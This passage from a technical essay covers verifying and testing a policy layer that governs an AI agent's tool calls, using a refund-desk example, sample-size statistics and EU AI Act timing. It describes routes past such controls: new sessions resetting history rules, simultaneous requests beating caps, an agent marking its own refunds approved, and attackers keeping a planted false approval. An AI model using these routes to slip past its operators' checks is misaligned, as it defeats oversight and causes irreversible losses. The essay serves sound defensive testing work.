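Cedar evaluates each request separately, so it can't express R3. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports on a newer language whose rules can refer to what an agent did earlier. AgentCore supports this language, but Cedar's analysis tools don't work on rules about earlier actions. The refund desk could therefore have proofs for R1 and R2, but would have to rely on tests for R3.

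According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, a rule considers only events from the same session, and the caller supplies the session's ID. AWS warns that a limit on the number of calls resets with each new session. R3 would have the same weakness. If the support agent's software opened a new session after reading a customer's record, the layer would find no earlier read and allow the email to the courier. A negative test of R3 should open a new session between the read and the email.

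Calls that arrive together can also get past a cap. InfoQ retells an example in which an agent requests three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment, under a cap of $5,000. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because none has completed yet, while a rule that adds up requests denies the third. If the refund desk capped the total refunded on an order to stop split refunds, two simultaneous requests for $450 could get past the cap in the same way. A test that sends the second request after the first has finished would miss this.

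### What a proof about the policy leaves out

The proof covers the policy's text, but not the code that carries calls to the decision point. The defect in Oathpost's hook caused damage before any policy ran. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a check on traffic through the company's gateways, so the check doesn't cover calls that reach a tool by another route.

The proof also assumes that the inputs are true. AWS distinguishes a customer's tier, which comes from a login token that the model can't alter, from an order quantity, which the model writes into the tool call. R2 can safely use the amount the model supplies, as long as the payment service pays that same amount. But if "approved" were an argument of the call, the policy would provably deny every large refund not marked as approved, and the payments agent could still mark its own refunds as approved.

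The rule may also not match what the shop wanted. A solver will confirm that R2 stops any individual refund above $500 that lacks approval, but two refunds of $450 will still go out.

### The limit for a sample with no violations

Live agents, classifiers and most interception code cannot be proven free of violations. When tests of them find no violations, that result comes from a sample, and the sample's size limits what it can show.

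Suppose each forbidden attempt has the same chance *p* of getting through, independently of the others. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is large, a clean result is unlikely. The usual convention is to rule out any *p* that would give a clean result less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the highest rate that survives:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

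The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three.

Microsoft's fixed rule for its bank agent had no violations in 72 cases, and each of its fixes for false claims of authority had none in 120. The first result is compatible with a true rate of up to 4.1%, the second with up to 2.5%. The limit means more when it is turned into a number of violations. Suppose the refund desk's agents attempt 1,000 forbidden refunds a year:

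| Clean attempts in the test | Upper limit on the rate | Expected violations a year at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 72 | 4.1% | 41 |
| 120 | 2.5% | 25 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.1 |

At $900 each, 41 violations would cost the shop almost $37,000. The limit is the highest rate reasonably consistent with the evidence, and the true rate may well be zero. But to be 95% confident of having at least a 95% chance of a year without violations, the shop would need about 58,000 clean attempts.

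Medicine has used the same arithmetic for decades. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the limit for small trials in which no patient suffers a side effect, and warn against concluding that such a treatment is harmless. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking of any trial that reports no harm how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, how many patients they studied, and for how long. The formula accounts only for the number studied. Thoroughness has to be checked with a positive control, because a test that can't detect a payment will report zero violations at any sample size.

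Researchers now apply the formula to AI agents. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage networks, notes that claiming a damage rate below 1% takes a few hundred clean runs for each combination it tests. *CORE-RL* (2026) requires only 90% confidence in a rate below 5%, which takes about 45 clean runs. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, criticise the common practice of letting an agent perform an action unattended after ten clean approvals, because ten clean results can't exclude a failure rate as high as 25.9%.

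### Counting the right cases

The *n* in the formula should be the number of attempts that tested the rule. Microsoft's original bank agent misbehaved in only about six of the 72 cases, so perhaps only six tested the new rule. In that case, the 4.1% limit applies to the agent and the rule together. For the rule alone, with six attempts and no violations, the limit is 39%.

This makes evidence from live runs expensive. If an agent attempts the forbidden action in 17.2% of runs, as the airline agent with the stronger model did, getting 3,000 attempts takes about 17,400 runs, which cost about $35,000 at $2 per run.

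Each part of the sample also has its own limit. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety staff calculate this limit for each age group and sex. If the 72 cases were split evenly among the bank's four services, each service would have 18 cases with no violations and a limit of 15%. The refund desk needs a separate count for each rule at each interception point.

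Repeating the same cases adds less evidence than the number of runs suggests. If a tester runs 72 cases five times each and sees no violation, putting 360 into the formula gives a limit of 0.8%. But if the layer is fixed code that gives the same answer every time, the other four runs of each case add nothing, and the limit is still 4.1%. With a live agent, repeats show how much its behaviour varies on those 72 cases, but not how it would behave on others. Cases that one model wrote from one template have a milder form of the same problem.

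Rerunning the suite until it comes up clean makes a clean result weaker evidence. If the true violation rate is 4%, a set of 72 cases has about a 5% chance of showing no violations. A team that reran it up to 20 times, adjusting the prompt slightly after each failure, would have about a two in three chance of getting a clean run even if none of the adjustments helped. The upper limit that a clean run places on the violation rate is valid only if the sample size was fixed beforehand. A tester who wants to keep checking and stop when the risk looks low enough needs a different method. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) provides one, with an upper limit on the chance of a new kind of failure that stays valid at every check.

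### A search by an adversary that found nothing

The formula assumes that future attempts will resemble the tested ones, but an attacker has good reason to try something different. Suppose the layer misreads an unusual way of writing an amount, which appears in one refund in a million. A random sample of 3,000 refunds has a 0.3% chance of including it, but an attacker who discovers the fault will use it every time and always succeed.

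Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) isolate this assumption in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*. They study what an agent's failure at every step of a dangerous task in testing implies about many attempts after release. Their limits hold if the chance of success at each step, whatever has happened before, is never higher in use than in the test. They state that the test doesn't check this.

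They also show that one clean record can support very different claims, depending on how much progress an attacker loses when a step fails. At the refund desk, an attacker might need to plant a false approval and then get the refund paid. Suppose each step works once in 1,000 tries and the attacker has 100 tries in all. If every failure sends the attacker back to the start, the chance of success is about 0.01%. If the false approval stays on record while the attacker retries the refund, the chance is about 0.5%, nearly fifty times higher. In one of the paper's own examples, ten clean tests at each of four steps support the claim that the risk stays below 1% for 169 tries if failures erase all progress, but for only ten tries if the attacker keeps it. A shop can reduce the risk by cancelling an approval whenever a refund that relies on it fails.

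An adversarial search that finds no violations therefore doesn't establish a violation rate. Its strength as evidence depends on the attacker, so the report should state what the attacker knew about the layer, how many tries it had, what feedback it received, and whether the same attacks worked with the layer switched off. For example, "No way past R2 in 5,000 tries, by an attacker that could read the policy and see every denial" is more useful than "Withstood red-teaming", which leaves out all of these details.

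For R2, the proof is the best protection against an attacker because it leaves no amount that breaks the rule for the attacker to find. The search can then focus on the proof's assumptions.

### A release rule

Somebody has to decide whether this evidence is enough to put the layer into service. The decision is easier to defend if the test results keep four outcomes apart:

| Verdict | In a test of R2 | What to do |
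|---|---|---|
| Pass | The call arrived, the layer denied it citing R2, no money moved, and the log has the denial. | Count it. |
| Violation | The layer allowed the call, the money moved anyway, or the denial is missing from the log. | Repair the layer. |
| Incomplete | The run finished without exercising R2, for example because the agent never requested the refund. | Repair the scenario. |
| Test error | The script crashed, or the ledger was unreachable. | Repair the test and run it again. |

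An inconclusive result or an error does not count as a pass. Test engineers have long distinguished between such outcomes. ETSI's *LibCommon_VerdictControl*, a code library from the European telecommunications standards body, records a timeout as "inconclusive" and an error as "fail". For AI agents, Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, uses pass, fail and indeterminate. Song counts an indeterminate result as a failure if the rule concerns safety, but leaves it out of the total and reports it separately if the rule concerns quality.

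The refund desk's release rule could then be:

1. The shop sets every threshold before the tests run.
2. One violation in any run blocks the release, however many repeats passed.
3. Every forbidden case passes at every interception point. If the harm could be undone, a named owner may accept a listed gap.
4. Rules against irreversible harm need further evidence.
5. The layer wrongly refuses no more than 2% of legitimate requests.

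The first condition stops a team from choosing a threshold that its results already meet. When qualifying agents for deployment, *READY or Not* (2026) likewise chooses its thresholds on one set of cases and freezes them before opening the other. Song supports the second condition, requiring every repeat of a safety scenario to pass, while the template for quality rules requires 95%. Song offers a constructed example but no controlled experiment, so the case for these thresholds rests on the reasoning behind them.

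The shop can't recall a refund or an email once it has been sent, so R2 and R3 fall under the fourth condition. For R2, the shop could ask for a proof of the policy, 3,000 generated cases with no violations at each interception point, a test that attempts a forbidden refund while the decision point is down, and an adversarial search with a stated budget. The figure of 3,000 assumes that the shop expects 1,000 forbidden attempts a year and can tolerate one loss. R3 has no proof, so its sequences should get more tests and more of the attacker's time.

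For some actions, an agent should never be allowed to act alone, however clean its record. Taneja and Weber let agents earn the right to perform an action unattended by meeting thresholds derived from the operator's stated risk tolerance, but 13 of their 33 classes of action never qualify. Under R2, refunds above $500 never qualify either.

The last condition rules out a layer that refuses everything, which would meet the first four. Microsoft's classifier had no violations in 120 cases but mishandled 27% of permitted behaviour, so it would fail this condition. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) also checks for this problem, running ordinary tasks with and without added safety rules in an agent's prompt to see whether the rules make the agent less useful. By the same sample-size arithmetic as before, showing with 95% confidence that the rate of wrongful refusals is below 2% takes 149 legitimate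 requests with no refusals, or 236 with one.

### When to test again

A result of zero violations applies only to the version tested. Song argues that most changes to an agent's behaviour start outside the team that owns it, such as when a supplier retires a model, somebody revises a policy, or another department changes a data format. Average accuracy can also hide new failures. In Song's example, an update raises accuracy from 86% to 91% but adds a 4% failure rate on a compliance rule.

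Rerunning everything after every change would be safest, but the live tests are too expensive for that. At the refund desk, this would be a reasonable minimum:

| Change | What to run again |
|---|---|
| A tool is new or has changed. | The table of forbidden pairs, and the test of which tools can cause each forbidden effect |
| The policy has changed. | The comparison with the old version, the proofs, all scripted tests, and the mutants of the changed rule |
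| The model or its prompt has changed. | The live tests, including those for wrongful refusals |
| An interception point or the decision point has changed. | All scripted and generated cases at every point, the outage tests, and the mutants of the code |
| The payment, mail or approval service has changed. | The positive controls first, then the scripted tests |

A new model doesn't affect the proof of R2 or the scripted tests, because neither uses the model. It does invalidate every rate measured with the old model, so those counts restart from zero. According to AWS, when somebody adds or updates a rule about history in AgentCore, the service invalidates open sessions and rejects the next request in each. A tester should check that the support agent can handle this, and that the new session doesn't let it send an email that R3 would have blocked in the old session.

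### What EU law requires

The nearest legal counterpart to this release rule is Article 9 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage risk throughout a system's life and to review and update that process regularly. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 9*, requires testing before a system goes on the market or into service, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. The remaining risk from each hazard, and the overall remaining risk, must be judged acceptable.

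The release rule would fit these requirements quite well. It sets its thresholds in advance, and its limit on wrongful refusals addresses the article's requirement that a system perform consistently for its intended purpose. But the article doesn't specify a threshold, confidence level or number of cases, and it doesn't mention negative tests or positive controls. A provider could define its metric as violations per test, run 72 cases and report zero. Someone would still have to judge whether 4.1% is an acceptable limit.

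The technical standards that are supposed to fill in such details are late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites the delay as one reason for changing the timetable. Article 9 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. As of December 2026, Article 9 does not yet bind anyone. A refund desk probably falls into neither group, so its owner would be adopting these tests voluntarily.

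Most high-risk systems already in service on those dates must meet the requirements only if their design later changes significantly. Those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. An operator of a system already in service has a second reason to keep a dated record of every change to its tools, policy, model and interception points, because a large enough change would make Article 9 apply to the system.
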